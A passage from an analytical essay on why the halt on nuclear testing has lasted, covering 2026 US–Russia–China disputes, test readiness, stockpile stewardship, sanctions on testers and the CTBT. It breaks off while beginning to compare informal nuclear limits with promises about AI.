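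An amendment to a spending bill is more promising, because a president who vetoes the bill also loses its other funding. Congress used such an amendment to get the first President Bush to accept the 1992 testing halt. In 2020, after reports that officials in Trump's first administration had discussed a nuclear test, the House voted 227 to 179 to forbid spending on one. A Senate committee had approved $10 million to shorten the time needed to carry out a test. The final defence bill contained neither provision.

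Republicans lost control of Congress in November 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). When the new Congress meets in January 2027, opponents of testing will have a better chance to attach a ban to the budget. Until then, Trump can order preparations with money Congress has already approved for keeping the Nevada site ready.

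### Moscow, Vienna and Shenzhen

Russian officials objected to the American statements throughout 2026. In July the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called them an alarming signal that the United States meant to act without regard for the CTBT, according to the Russian state outlet RT. On the treaty's thirtieth anniversary in September she described Trump's order as "a direct threat" to the moratorium. She said Russia would respond if others tested, but announced no Russian preparations.

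On 15 November, Ulyanov was slightly more hopeful, saying that it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing but that the nuclear powers could prevent it by strictly observing their moratoria, as Russia intended to do. He also said that the United States had no evidence of secret Russian or Chinese tests and could not have any. The next day, Floyd told Kommersant that it worried him when states allowed for a return to testing.

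By then Trump, Putin and Xi were about to meet. New START had expired on 5 February, leaving no limit on the two largest arsenals for the first time in more than fifty years. Vesti reported that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi had agreed that reducing nuclear arsenals would require top-level talks that included Russia.

The three leaders met for about 90 minutes in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November and issued a "Declaration toward Peace". It has two sentences about nuclear weapons. In one, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Reagan and Gorbachev first declared in 1985. In the other, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

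Neither sentence mentions testing. The leaders could have renewed their moratoria without giving anything up, since Russia and China say they are keeping theirs, but a joint promise would have been awkward for Trump while his order stood. They also gave no date or place for the dialogue and announced no talks on reducing arsenals. According to Reuters, Putin told reporters afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

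The promised dialogue could still be useful, because testing counts as a nuclear risk and the United States and China were already discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. But the leaders did not resolve their conflicting accounts of the moratorium.

### How quickly could they test?

Test readiness is the time a state would need to carry out a test once ordered to. Rusten writes that the United States, Russia and China all run programmes to maintain it. Only the United States has published detailed estimates. In a plan for the 2018 budget year, its National Nuclear Security Administration gave three:

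- 6 to 10 months for a simple test, if the government waived some of the usual rules
- 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented test of an existing type of warhead
- 60 months for a test to develop a new capability

A simple test would be a demonstration in which engineers set off an existing warhead in a sealed shaft. Seismographs would roughly measure the yield, and other governments would notice the test. Weapon designers would learn little beyond that the warhead worked.

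A useful test needs instruments close to the device, which must record the radiation from the explosion and send the data up cables to the surface in the tiny fraction of a second before the blast destroys them. Staff must design the measurements around a particular question, build and calibrate the equipment, and keep gas from leaking through the cables or the shaft. The last American test was in 1992, so most of the people who did this work have retired. Kennedy faced a milder version of this problem in 1961, when the first test, prepared within two weeks, yielded only 2.6 kilotons.

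Russian officials have given different estimates of how soon testing could resume. Andrei Sinitsyn, the commander of the Novaya Zemlya site, said in a newspaper interview in September 2024 that its laboratories and staff were ready and testing could begin "at any moment", though he had reason to sound prepared in public. At Putin's meeting in November 2025, General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, said that preparations could take from several months to several years, depending on the type of test. His range is close to the American one, but he was arguing for an early start and so had reason to make the work sound slow.

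China has published no estimate, so outsiders study satellite images. CNN published images in 2023 showing new tunnels, roads and storage buildings at all three countries' test sites. That December, The New York Times described an analysis by Renny Babiarz, a former Pentagon analyst, of a drilling rig at Lop Nur. The rig seemed to be boring a vertical shaft up to a third of a mile deep.

The depth of a shaft limits the size of the explosion it can safely contain. By the American rule of thumb, the minimum depth in feet is 400 times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. A shaft a third of a mile deep, or about 1,760 feet, could therefore hold a test of roughly 85 kilotons, far more than any of the small explosions that the United States says China has conducted. This is only a rough guide, because the rock at Lop Nur differs from the rock in Nevada. A shaft is also better evidence of what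 China could do than of what it has decided to do, since a government that expected other countries to resume testing might well dig one as a precaution.

If all three began preparing on the same day, the United States would probably not be the first to test by much, if at all. Russia claims to need less time for a demonstration. Any American advantage would be in the quality of the measurements and would take years to show.

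### The case for testing

Supporters of testing usually cite the reliability of warheads first, as the treaty's opponents did in the Senate in 1999. The newest American warhead designs are more than thirty years old. Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons "in the real world" and not rely only on computer models.

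The US energy and defence secretaries have certified every year since 1996 that the arsenal does not need explosive testing, as Rusten points out. They did so throughout Trump's first term too. The certifications depend on a large programme of experiments and computation.

A few tests would also add little statistical evidence. If 90 per cent of a certain type of warhead work, a single test has a 90 per cent chance of success, so it would probably miss the problem. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent work, the laboratories would need 29 successes in a row, because 0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times is just below 0.05. Nobody is proposing close to that many tests of each type in the arsenal. This calculation somewhat understates the value of a well-instrumented explosion, which also gives physicists data for improving their models. It is still a good argument against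 a quick demonstration, which would provide almost no such data.

New designs are a better argument for testing. A computer model is most reliable for weapons similar to those that provided its data, and less reliable the more a design differs from them. This is why the United States is keeping its next submarine warhead, the W93, close to designs it has already tested. A government that wanted a very different weapon would need to test it. Trump's officials have not said that they want one, but Putin mentioned the issue in October 2023, and the Polish Institute of International Affairs cites China's progress with small new warheads as a reason the others might resume testing.

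A country might also test to put pressure on its rivals. In 2020, American officials reportedly thought that a test would give them leverage over Russia and China in arms control talks. Some Russian commentators hoped that a test would frighten Western governments into ending their military aid to Ukraine. Khrushchev had similar hopes in 1961, and the United States answered his tests with its own. Threatening to test might work better than testing, because the other side can respond with a test of its own. Neither side would then have gained an advantage, though both would have more data and trust each other less.

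The Trump administration most often argues from fairness. Yeaw said that if Russia and China are learning from small secret tests, the United States is at "an intolerable disadvantage". Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, defends Trump's order on similar grounds in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2026). He cites a congressional committee that wrote in the 1990s that Chinese tests of thermonuclear warheads "may be continuing" at Lop Nur. American suspicion is therefore at least a quarter of a century old, but a possibility raised in the 1990s is weak support for a decision now.

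Even if China has tested at a few hundred tons, the United States would be at a disadvantage only if it lacked the knowledge that such tests provide, a step in the argument that supporters tend to skip. The United States has more than a thousand explosions on record, many of them small, so it very likely has most of that knowledge already.

### Who would learn most

Opponents reply that the United States has the most to lose from a general return to testing. Ten more tests each would increase the American total by about 1 per cent, the Russian total by 1.4 per cent and the Chinese total by 22 per cent, while North Korea's would rise from 6 to 16. These percentages are a crude measure of how much each country would learn, since a modern test produces far better data than one from the 1950s, but the order of the countries is right.

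Specialists interviewed for *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. "China needs [testing] much more than the U.S. does," the nuclear engineer Julien de Troullioud de Lanversin said in *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*. Since its last test, China has built its arsenal up to more than 600 warheads.

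India also has reason to test again. It said that one of its 1998 explosions was thermonuclear, but K. Santhanam, a scientist who helped run the tests, said in 2009 that the device had fallen well short of its planned yield. If the larger powers resumed testing, India could try again with much less diplomatic damage, and Pakistan would almost certainly respond.

Supporters of testing can answer that China may already be testing in secret, in which case American restraint is not stopping it from learning. China could learn from very small explosions. But secret tests must be small, and an explosion of a few hundred tons cannot confirm the full yield of a new thermonuclear warhead. An open return to testing would remove that limit, so a stronger suspicion that China wants better warheads gives the United States more reason to keep full-scale tests from resuming.

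Rusten therefore thinks that China is extremely unlikely to give up its moratorium while the United States and Russia keep theirs, even though it would gain more than either from testing. She worries more about one of those two going first. Resumption would also damage the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate a test ban helped persuade the other members to extend that treaty indefinitely in 1995. She suggests that the United States and China ratify the CTBT together and that Russia ratify it again, although she thinks the Trump administration is unlikely to take this up. Russia, at least, would find it difficult to refuse its part, because it argued that parity with the United States required it to cancel its ratification in 2023, and by the same argument it would have to ratify again if the United States ratified.

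## Why has the halt on testing lasted?

None of the five oldest nuclear powers has openly tested since China's last explosion in July 1996. In the thirty years since then, three other countries have tested, the US Senate has rejected the test ban treaty, and Russia has invaded Ukraine and withdrawn its ratification. People usually give four explanations for why the halt survived, and each predicts something different:

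- The five no longer needed tests. In that case the states that tested later should be ones with little data of their own, and the five should return to testing if their old data stop being good enough.
- Each of the five feared what its rivals would learn. The country with the most data should then value the halt most, and should lose interest in it once it believes its rivals are testing anyway.
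- An international norm made testing costly. Countries that test should then pay for it, and governments should hide or deny any tests they carry out.
- The CTBT worked without being in force. States should then have changed their behaviour around the time they signed, and signatories should behave differently from states that stayed out.

### How stockpile stewardship works

The United States replaced testing with stockpile stewardship, a programme that keeps warheads reliable through computation, laboratory experiments and inspection. Clinton ordered it in 1993. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, writes in a 2025 essay reprinted in Vandenbroeck's *Nuclear Testing* that the laboratories could build reliable weapons without fully understanding the science while they could test, but had to gain that understanding under stewardship.

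A modern warhead goes off in steps. Chemical explosive crushes a hollow plutonium core, the "pit", until fission begins. The heat fuses a little hydrogen gas inside the pit, and neutrons from the fusion speed up the fission, a process called boosting. Radiation from this first stage, the primary, then compresses and ignites the second stage. Without a nuclear explosion, scientists can reproduce only parts of this sequence, so they study each part separately.

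To study how the pit is crushed, Los Alamos uses two X-ray machines to photograph a mock pit made of another heavy metal as explosives drive it inward. Scientists use real plutonium in subcritical experiments, which they conduct in tunnels deep under Nevada. The United States had conducted 34 of these experiments by May 2024 and planned to reach three a year by the end of the decade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

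To study fusion, the National Ignition Facility at Livermore fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder, which fills with X-rays that squeeze a peppercorn-sized capsule of hydrogen isotopes. On 5 December 2022, a shot for the first time released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the shot released 3.15, about the energy of three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT. Scientists can study fusing material directly at the facility, but the capsule is nothing like a warhead in size or shape, so they need computer models to apply the results to weapons.

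Scientists check their computer models by simulating old nuclear tests and comparing the results with what instruments recorded at the time. If the two agree, they use the models to calculate how a warhead with aged or replaced parts should behave now. Livermore's El Capitan, a supercomputer dedicated in 2025, can do more than a billion billion calculations a second for this work.

The results consist of a margin and an uncertainty. In an invented example, a second stage needs at least 5 kilotons from the primary to ignite, and the models predict 8 kilotons, plus or minus 1.5. The margin is 3 kilotons, twice the uncertainty, so the warhead should work. Ageing can reduce the margin, and poor knowledge of ageing increases the uncertainty.

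### Plutonium ageing

The pits are the hardest part to judge. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so only about one atom in 700 decays in fifty years. But each decay leaves a helium atom in the metal and drives a uranium atom through it, knocking thousands of neighbouring atoms out of place. Most of them settle back into place, which is one reason the metal lasts as well as it does.

JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), a review that Congress ordered, reports that tests of plutonium before 2010 found no decline in the properties that matter to a weapon. Later tests found some effects, and in 2021 the government began a ten-year research plan. Halfway through the plan, JASON concluded that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes do not call present performance into question. It expects updated assessments for each type of warhead by 2030.

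JASON was less confident about the longer term. Predicting how the pits will age requires new subcritical experiments, and the facility for them in Nevada is behind schedule. JASON wants the experiments to begin before 2030 if possible and no later than 2035. The United States also has few replacement pits. Its only large pit factory, near Denver, stopped production in 1989, and Hecker writes that every attempt since then to replace it has met political opposition, delays or cost overruns.

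### Certification and cost

The yearly certification grew out of a conversation in July 1995. As Hecker tells it, General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked him whether he would have to tell Clinton that the weapons needed testing. Hecker said the stockpile was safe and reliable, but that Shalikashvili would need to ask again in later years. The directors of the three weapons laboratories have reported in writing every year since 1996, and Congress later made the assessments a legal requirement. Goodman and Mallin's *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?* dates the 2025 certification to 22 September, five weeks before Trump ordered testing to start.

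Stewardship is expensive. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) puts spending on the whole warhead programme at $20.4 billion for the 2026 budget year, with a request of $27.4 billion for 2027. Much of that pays for factories and building weapons. The account for research, design and certification, which includes the subcritical experiments and the plutonium studies, received $3.3 billion in 2026, or roughly $900,000 for each of the about 3,700 American warheads that Hecker counts.

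The money also won political support for the halt. The laboratories had wanted to keep testing, but a large scientific programme gave them a reason to accept a halt. That arrangement may be changing. In April 2026 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration told Congress that his agency would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on weapons production (Williams 2026).

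### Does confidence wear out?

Critics of stewardship focus on boosting, because subcritical experiments stop before it begins. If the gas in the pit fails to fuse properly, the first stage may be too weak to ignite the second, leaving the warhead close to a dud. Schneider cites the 1995 JASON study, which found that tests of up to 500 tons would let scientists study how the gas ignites and begins to burn. Paul Robinson, a former director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, recalled that the laboratories asked that year for a limit somewhat below a kiloton to check whether first stages were working. John Foster, a former director of Livermore, thought even explosions of less than a ton could give high confidence in a weapon's performance at low yield.

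Hecker concedes part of this. He writes that thirty years of stewardship have brought "improved understanding but not necessarily improved confidence", and that full-scale tests would answer some pressing questions about old and remanufactured pits. During the testing years the military replaced its weapons so often that the laboratories rarely tested an old one, so the models rest on data from weapons that were mostly much younger than those now in service.

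But a few tests would not fill that gap, and they could take money and people away from work that could. Hecker told Senator Jon Kyl in the 1990s that long-term confidence would suffer if the country gave up a strong stewardship programme for "an occasional nuclear test". Scientists have also learned things that they never learned from testing. According to a proposed U.S. Senate amendment (2025), former Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz said in 2015 that the laboratory directors claimed to understand far more about how the weapons work than their predecessors did in the testing era.

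The directors are assessing their own programme, so their judgement calls for some caution. But they are not natural opponents of testing, since their predecessors asked to keep small tests in 1995, and JASON, in an outside review, reached the same conclusion about the present. The case that confidence will erode is stronger for the 2030s and 2040s, particularly if the new facilities are delayed further. GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes that many of the buildings where this science is done are decades old.

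The idea that the five had less need to test fits the later record quite well. India had carried out one test before 1998, and Pakistan and North Korea had carried out none. All three stopped after a handful of tests. The explanation fits China less well. China has carried out 45 tests, is building up its arsenal quickly and has published little about its substitutes for testing, so on technical grounds alone it had good reason to resume long ago.

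### What rivals would learn

China's restraint makes more sense if governments also consider what their rivals would gain from testing. Kulacki (2025) argues in *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* that China would gain the most data from a general return to testing. But a Chinese test would "almost inevitably" set off an Indian one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and China would then have a neighbor with better thermonuclear weapons.

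The United States has "much more to lose by going back to testing," Hecker told The New York Times in *Trump's Talk of Nuclear Tests Recalls Fears of the Cold War*. In 2012 the National Academies of Sciences similarly thought that the very smallest tests could help Russia somewhat to maintain or modernise its weapons, but would be of limited value to the United States, which has better tools, the Hoover Institution reports.

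American decisions in the 1990s suggest that officials thought this way. China and France each carried out at least six tests shortly before signing the treaty, while the United States gave up the 15 that Congress had allowed. Hecker thought this left China and France better prepared for a ban than the United States. Clinton accepted the imbalance because he wanted both countries to stop testing afterwards.

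The same reasoning can also break a halt, because it gives a country no reason to hold back once it believes others are learning from secret tests. In 1999 Robinson warned the Senate that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it alone kept strictly to zero yield (quoted in Schneider 2025, *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*). American officials used the same phrase in 2026 to justify a return to testing.

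Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in September 2026 that the US administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive tests, though he believed it was still exploring its options. The 2027 budget request had no line for testing nuclear weapons, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). The United States has accused Russia of small secret tests since 2019, yet it has not resumed explosive testing in the seven years since. Tests with yields of a few pounds or tons of TNT may be too small to be worth matching if doing so would lead every other country to test at full scale.

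The senators who voted against the treaty in 1999 compared a world in which only honest countries stopped testing with one in which no country did. They thought the United States could stop on its own terms without giving up its right to resume. Fear of what other countries would learn from testing does not explain American policy towards the treaty, because the United States had the most to lose from a general return to testing and so ought to have been the first to ratify a ban.

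### India and Pakistan

If a norm against testing has force, it should affect how other countries treated the states that broke it. India announced five explosions on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests on 28 and 30 May. The Glenn amendment, an American law of 1994, required President Clinton to punish both. He cut off most aid, arms sales and government-backed credit, barred American banks from lending to the two governments, and opposed World Bank loans to them. Japan, a large donor to both, froze new aid. The UN Security Council condemned the tests in Resolution 1172 and demanded that the two countries conduct no more, but it imposed no sanctions.

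Pakistan suffered more than India because it was short of foreign currency and depended on international loans. India's economy kept growing at about 6 per cent a year. The American penalties began to weaken within two months. In July Congress exempted credit for food exports, since American farmers were about to lose sales of wheat to Pakistan, and in the autumn it let Clinton waive much of the rest. President George W. Bush lifted what remained on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, because he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

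India declared a moratorium in May 1998 and Pakistan did so in June, when the sanctions had hardly had time to work. India said its tests had given it data for computer simulations and for subcritical experiments, if it chose to conduct them. In February 1999 the two governments reaffirmed their moratoria in a joint memorandum at Lahore. Each kept the right to test if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, language they borrowed from the withdrawal clause of the CTBT, which neither had joined.

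India's position improved further in September 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the group's rule against selling reactors and fuel to countries that do not accept inspections of all their nuclear work. The group, whose members control most trade in nuclear technology, had formed in response to India's first test in 1974. The day before the exemption, India repeated its promise not to test. Several members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, wanted trade to stop automatically if India broke that promise, but the group agreed only to consult. American law is stricter, and if India tests, it ends the American exemption that allows nuclear trade with India.

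So India suffered little for testing in 1998, and ten years later other countries rewarded it. That history offers little deterrent to testing. But the reward came with an expectation that India would not test again, and India would now lose much more by testing than it did in 1998. It has kept its promise not to test for 28 years, although at least one of its own scientists has doubts about its thermonuclear design.

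### North Korea

North Korea faced much harsher penalties. The Security Council passed new sanctions after each of its six tests, and China and Russia voted for them every time.

| Test | Resolution | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 1718 | No trade in heavy weapons or in goods for nuclear and missile programmes; no luxury imports |
| May 2009 | 1874 | No arms exports; searches of suspicious cargo |
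| February 2013 | 2094 | Limits on bank transfers and bulk cash |
| January 2016 | 2270 | Limits on mineral exports; searches of all cargo |
| September 2016 | 2321 | A cap on coal exports |
| September 2017 | 2375 | No textile exports; limits on oil imports |

North Korea tested five more times after the first sanctions resolution, so the sanctions did not deter it. Because the sanctions were also a response to its missile launches, it is hard to say what penalties a nuclear test alone would have brought.

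In April 2018 Kim Jong Un announced that North Korea would stop testing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles because his weapons no longer needed the tests. The next month his engineers blew up tunnels at the test site in front of foreign journalists. He was about to meet President Trump and wanted relief from sanctions, so pressure probably contributed to the decision. Talks failed in 2019, and around the new year Kim said he no longer felt bound by the pause. He resumed long-range missile tests in 2022, but not nuclear tests. Sanctions cannot be the whole reason for this restraint, because Russia has since become much less willing to enforce them. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored compliance. Goodman and Mallin write that North Korea has no formal moratorium today and remains ready to test.

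### How strong is the norm?

The penalties suggest that the norm against testing is weak at stopping a determined government and that violators are punished unevenly. India, a large democracy that the United States wanted as a partner against China, recovered quickly. North Korea had no such value to anyone and is still under sanctions. Smith (2024) writes that countries seeking nuclear weapons will be guided by any American decision on testing, but North Korea began testing after the United States had refrained for fourteen years.

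None of the five would face penalties like these. Each can veto Security Council sanctions against itself, and the Glenn amendment applies only to states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as nuclear powers. They might expect a response more like the one to France's tests in 1995, which drew boycotts, riots and diplomatic protests, but no official sanctions to match those on North Korea. Testing would also weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which benefits the five more than anyone else.

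What the five say is better evidence for the norm. In 2009 they joined the rest of the Security Council in supporting Resolution 1887, which calls on all states to refrain from testing (Arms Control Association, *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT*, 2026). Russia and China deny the American accusations against them and do not defend a right to small explosions. American officials present a return to testing as a response to tests by others. All three countries evidently expect to lose something by being the first to test openly.

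They have also chosen not to test as a threat. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, has argued for preparing to test, and International Policy Digest's *No, the United States Does Not Need to Test its Nukes* takes his main point to be that tests can deter an enemy in times of tension, whether or not there is a technical need for them. If that is true, a country with no technical need to test might still want to. Russia has been in such a time of tension since 2022 because of the war in Ukraine, but it has only threatened to test. A lack of technical need cannot explain that restraint. A more plausible reason is the likely reaction of other governments, including China and India, which buy Russian oil, though nobody outside the Kremlin knows how much this influenced the decision.

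### What the treaty did

Every nuclear test since September 1996 has been by a country that never signed the treaty, and no signatory has openly tested since signing. This does not show that signing prevents tests, because the two groups already differed before the treaty existed. States that planned to test stayed out. India refused to sign partly because it wanted to remain free to test, and a signature would hardly have stopped North Korea.

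The treaty's effect is easier to see in France and China, which hurried to finish their tests before signing and then stopped. They would have had no need to hurry if they had expected to go on testing afterwards. France also dismantled its Pacific test site within two years, so it would have to build a new one to test again. The United States, Russia and Britain had stopped before the negotiations began, so the treaty can't explain why they did. The first two had domestic reasons, and Britain had lost the use of the Nevada site. The treaty did give all three a reason not to resume, and in 1995 Clinton tied his moratorium to it.

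The monitoring network is the treaty's other clear contribution. The Arms Control Association describes it as more effective than the negotiators envisioned, even though it operates only provisionally. It matters most to a country that refrains from testing because it fears what its rivals would learn if testing resumed, since that country needs to know that they are refraining too. The network provides that assurance for full-scale tests but not for very small ones.

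The treaty left the status of the smallest tests uncertain and disputed because its text does not mention a limit of zero. Hecker recalls Russian colleagues complaining in the 1990s that such a limit made no sense and that nobody could verify it. They did not think the treaty ruled out hydronuclear experiments, the tiny tests that Los Alamos conducted during the first halt. According to Schneider, Viktor Mikhailov, then Russia's atomic energy minister, said openly that these experiments helped keep an arsenal reliable. The Hoover Institution notes that Russia and China say they observe a moratorium without saying what they count as a test.

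This vagueness may have helped the halt to last. If Russian scientists believed they could go on with very small experiments, a ban restricted them less than it restricted the Americans, and Moscow had less reason to abandon it. The main American argument for testing now rests on the same vagueness.

Neither the US Senate's rejection of the treaty in 1999 nor Russia's withdrawal of its ratification in 2023 led to tests. A sceptic can conclude that the treaty's legal standing never mattered much. Supporters of the treaty can answer that the signatures, the monitoring network and the duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose survived both events. The record of the 1990s supports a more limited claim than either, which is that the treaty brought in France and China and made large secret tests very difficult, while the United States and Russia had their own reasons to refrain.

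### The two halts compared

| | First halt, 1958–1961 | Second halt, since the early 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 34 months | More than 30 years since China's last test |
| Knowledge already gained | About 300 tests; warhead design still changing fast | 2,045 tests by the five; established designs |
| Substitutes for testing | Early computers and a few dozen tiny safety experiments | Supercomputers, lasers, X-ray machines and subcritical experiments, with yearly certification in the United States |
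| Monitoring | National sensors; the international control posts existed only on paper | 307 certified facilities; no inspections |
| Domestic law | None; government announcements only | An American ban, which lapsed in 1998; ratification by Britain and France, and by Russia until 2023 |
| Participants | Three; France tested outside it | The five, with India and Pakistan since 1998; North Korea has paused |
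| Crises survived | French tests, the shooting down of the U-2 and the failed Paris summit, but not Berlin | Tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea, the Senate vote, the war in Ukraine, Russia's withdrawal of ratification and, so far, the American threat to test |

The most important difference from 1958 is probably how much the nuclear powers had already learned from testing. In 1961 the Soviet Union thought it was behind, and a single autumn of testing taught it a great deal. By 1996 the five powers had about seven times as many tests to draw on as the three had in 1958, and the Russians no longer had to catch up on the basic design of missile warheads. A government under pressure in a crisis therefore had less to gain from resuming tests.

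Better monitoring only partly explains why the current halt has outlasted the 1958 moratorium. The Soviet government announced its tests in advance when it ended that moratorium, so there was no hidden explosion for a better network to catch. The modern network has kept suspicions that nobody can check from slowly eroding trust, at least for tests with yields above about 500 tons.

Domestic law mattered mainly at the beginning. It kept the United States from testing between 1992 and the treaty, but when India's tests lifted the ban in 1998, the United States did not resume testing. By then the laboratories had their new programme. They had also begun to lose the staff and equipment for testing, much as they had after 1958, and a president who wanted a useful test would have had to wait years. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has not funded test readiness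 as a separate programme since the 2010 budget year.

China is the country most like the Soviet Union of 1961, since it has far less test data than its main rival and is building many new weapons. But Khrushchev expected the United States to resume testing soon whatever he did. Until October 2025, China had no such expectation and could assume that other countries would not test if it did not. The American threat to test has made that assumption less safe.

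### How long might it last?

The length of the halt is some evidence about its future, though less than it seems. Suppose that every year there is the same chance, p, that at least one of the five will test. The chance of thirty years without a test is then (1 − p)^30.

If the yearly risk p is 1 per cent, the chance of thirty quiet years from 1997 to 2026 is 0.99^30, or about 74 per cent. If p is 9.5 per cent, the chance falls to 0.905^30, or about 5 per cent, which is unlikely but possible. Statisticians often reject a value only if it makes the observed record less than 5 per cent likely. By that standard, 9.5 per cent is the highest yearly risk consistent with the record.

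The record is consistent with a yearly risk of either 1 per cent or 9.5 per cent. The same calculation gives the halt a 74 per cent chance of lasting another thirty years at the lower risk and a 5 per cent chance at the higher.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a single figure in between. It first treats every value of p as equally likely, then adjusts for the thirty quiet years, which makes the chance of thirty more 31 in 61, or about 51 per cent. The starting assumption is arbitrary, so the result is only a rough guide.

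By the same method, an observer in August 1961, almost three years into the first halt, could have ruled out only yearly risks of a test above about 63 per cent. Thirty years without a test are much better evidence, but they do not rule out a test within the next decade. At a yearly risk of 9.5 per cent, the chance of one in that time is about 63 per cent.

The outlook is worse if tests by any state count. States tested in six of the thirty years (1998, 2006, 2009, 2013, 2016 and 2017), or one year in five. At that rate, the chance of thirty years without a test anywhere is about one in 800. The nine years without a test since 2017 may mean that the risk has fallen, but they are weak evidence, because even at the old rate a run of nine such years would happen about 13 per cent of the time.

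All these calculations assume that the risk is the same every year, but it surely varies. It was probably low around 2000, when relations among the five countries were better and their data were recent. It is probably higher now that one of them has announced that it will test. One test would also make others more likely, so the five countries' risks are not independent, and a yearly average does not capture them well.

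The answer also depends on what counts as a test. If China did set off a nuclear explosion at Lop Nur in June 2020, then at least one of the thirty years included a test by one of the five, and the highest yearly risk of a test that fits the record rises from 9.5 to about 15 per cent. If Russia has also produced small nuclear yields, as American officials say, then the five have all stopped only the explosions large enough for other countries to detect with confidence.

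## Could informal limits on AI outlast a formal AI agreement?

The halt on nuclear testing rests on promises that any of the five governments could withdraw with a single announcement, yet it has continued after several arms control treaties ended. Governments and companies have started to make similar promises about artificial intelligence (AI). How long these promises could last depends on why states make informal agreements and how closely developing an AI model resembles testing a bomb.

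### What informality gains and loses

The political scientist Lipson argued in *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991) that signing a treaty makes a state's promise more credible because the state risks its reputation if it breaks its word. States choose informal deals when they would rather not take that risk. Informal deals also let them avoid a visible pledge and a fight over ratification, act quickly and quietly, and change or drop the deal later. States can use such deals even when the stakes are high. An informal deal ended the Cuban missile crisis, with Kennedy secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey.

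Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, described international agreements on a scale from hard to soft law. At the hard end, obligations are precise and legally binding, and a third party has authority to interpret them. States and companies often prefer a softer deal because it takes less effort to negotiate and is easier to live with when the future is uncertain.

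Informal agreements are less credible. International law has few ways to enforce a promise, so the legal scholar Guzman found it puzzling that states weaken their commitments further by choosing soft law or leaving out monitoring. Much of this theory also has little evidence behind it. Koremenos (2014) wrote that, as far as she knew, nobody had systematically tested Lipson's ideas.

The testing halts support his claims about speed and flexibility. The first halt began ten weeks after Eisenhower's offer, while the CTBT is still not in force after thirty years. When Soviet tests broke Eisenhower's condition in the first week, he could continue the halt because no treaty obliged him to declare a violation. But the vague terms caused trouble. The United States decided in secret that its hydronuclear experiments were not tests, and nobody could say whether French explosions released the Soviet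 Union from its pledge.

But the second halt has been just as easy to leave as the first, and none of the five has openly left it. Informality makes a halt easier to leave, but that matters only if a government wants to leave.

Treaties also have informal parts. *What's left out and why?* examines why states write punishments into some agreements and leave them unwritten in others. The CTBT's text leaves out something more basic, the zero-yield standard, which rests on speeches and the negotiating record.

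### The withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

The United States and the Soviet Union made a much larger informal bargain in the autumn of 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use on or near a battlefield, off its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar promises and announced his one-year moratorium on nuclear tests in the same speech. Yeltsin confirmed and extended the Soviet promises in January 1992.

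Susan Koch, a former American official, recounts in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992* (2012) that a small group prepared Bush's announcement in about three weeks. The START treaty on long-range weapons, signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate. By the summer of 1992, the United States had finished its withdrawals, and Russia had collected the Soviet tactical weapons from the other former republics. START did not enter into force until December 1994.

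Neither side inspected the other or handed over figures. Estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 range from 12,000 to almost 22,000 warheads, according to the Arms Control Association, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of it Russia destroyed. In 2004 an American official, Stephen Rademaker, complained that Russia had not fully kept its promises on ground-based weapons. The Russian foreign ministry replied that these had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations. The United States did not redeploy the weapons it had withdrawn.

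The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which covered similar weapons, lasted 31 years. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors checked compliance for the first 13 years. The United States later accused Russia of breaking the treaty and withdrew in 2019. The promises of 1991 still partly hold after 35 years. But Putin announced in 2023 that Russia was moving tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus, and Congress has ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for American submarines by 2034.

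An informal arrangement can outlast a treaty because nobody has to act on a breach. It may also last even if one side keeps only some of its promises.

Circumstances also helped in 1991. Both armies had less and less use for these weapons, and both governments feared losing track of them as the Soviet Union broke up. The governments had come to see the weapons they gave up as a liability, and AI companies see their models very differently.

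### What AI companies have promised

A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, make the most capable AI models. They train each model by running vast numbers of calculations on specialised chips, first teaching it to predict text and then to carry out tasks.

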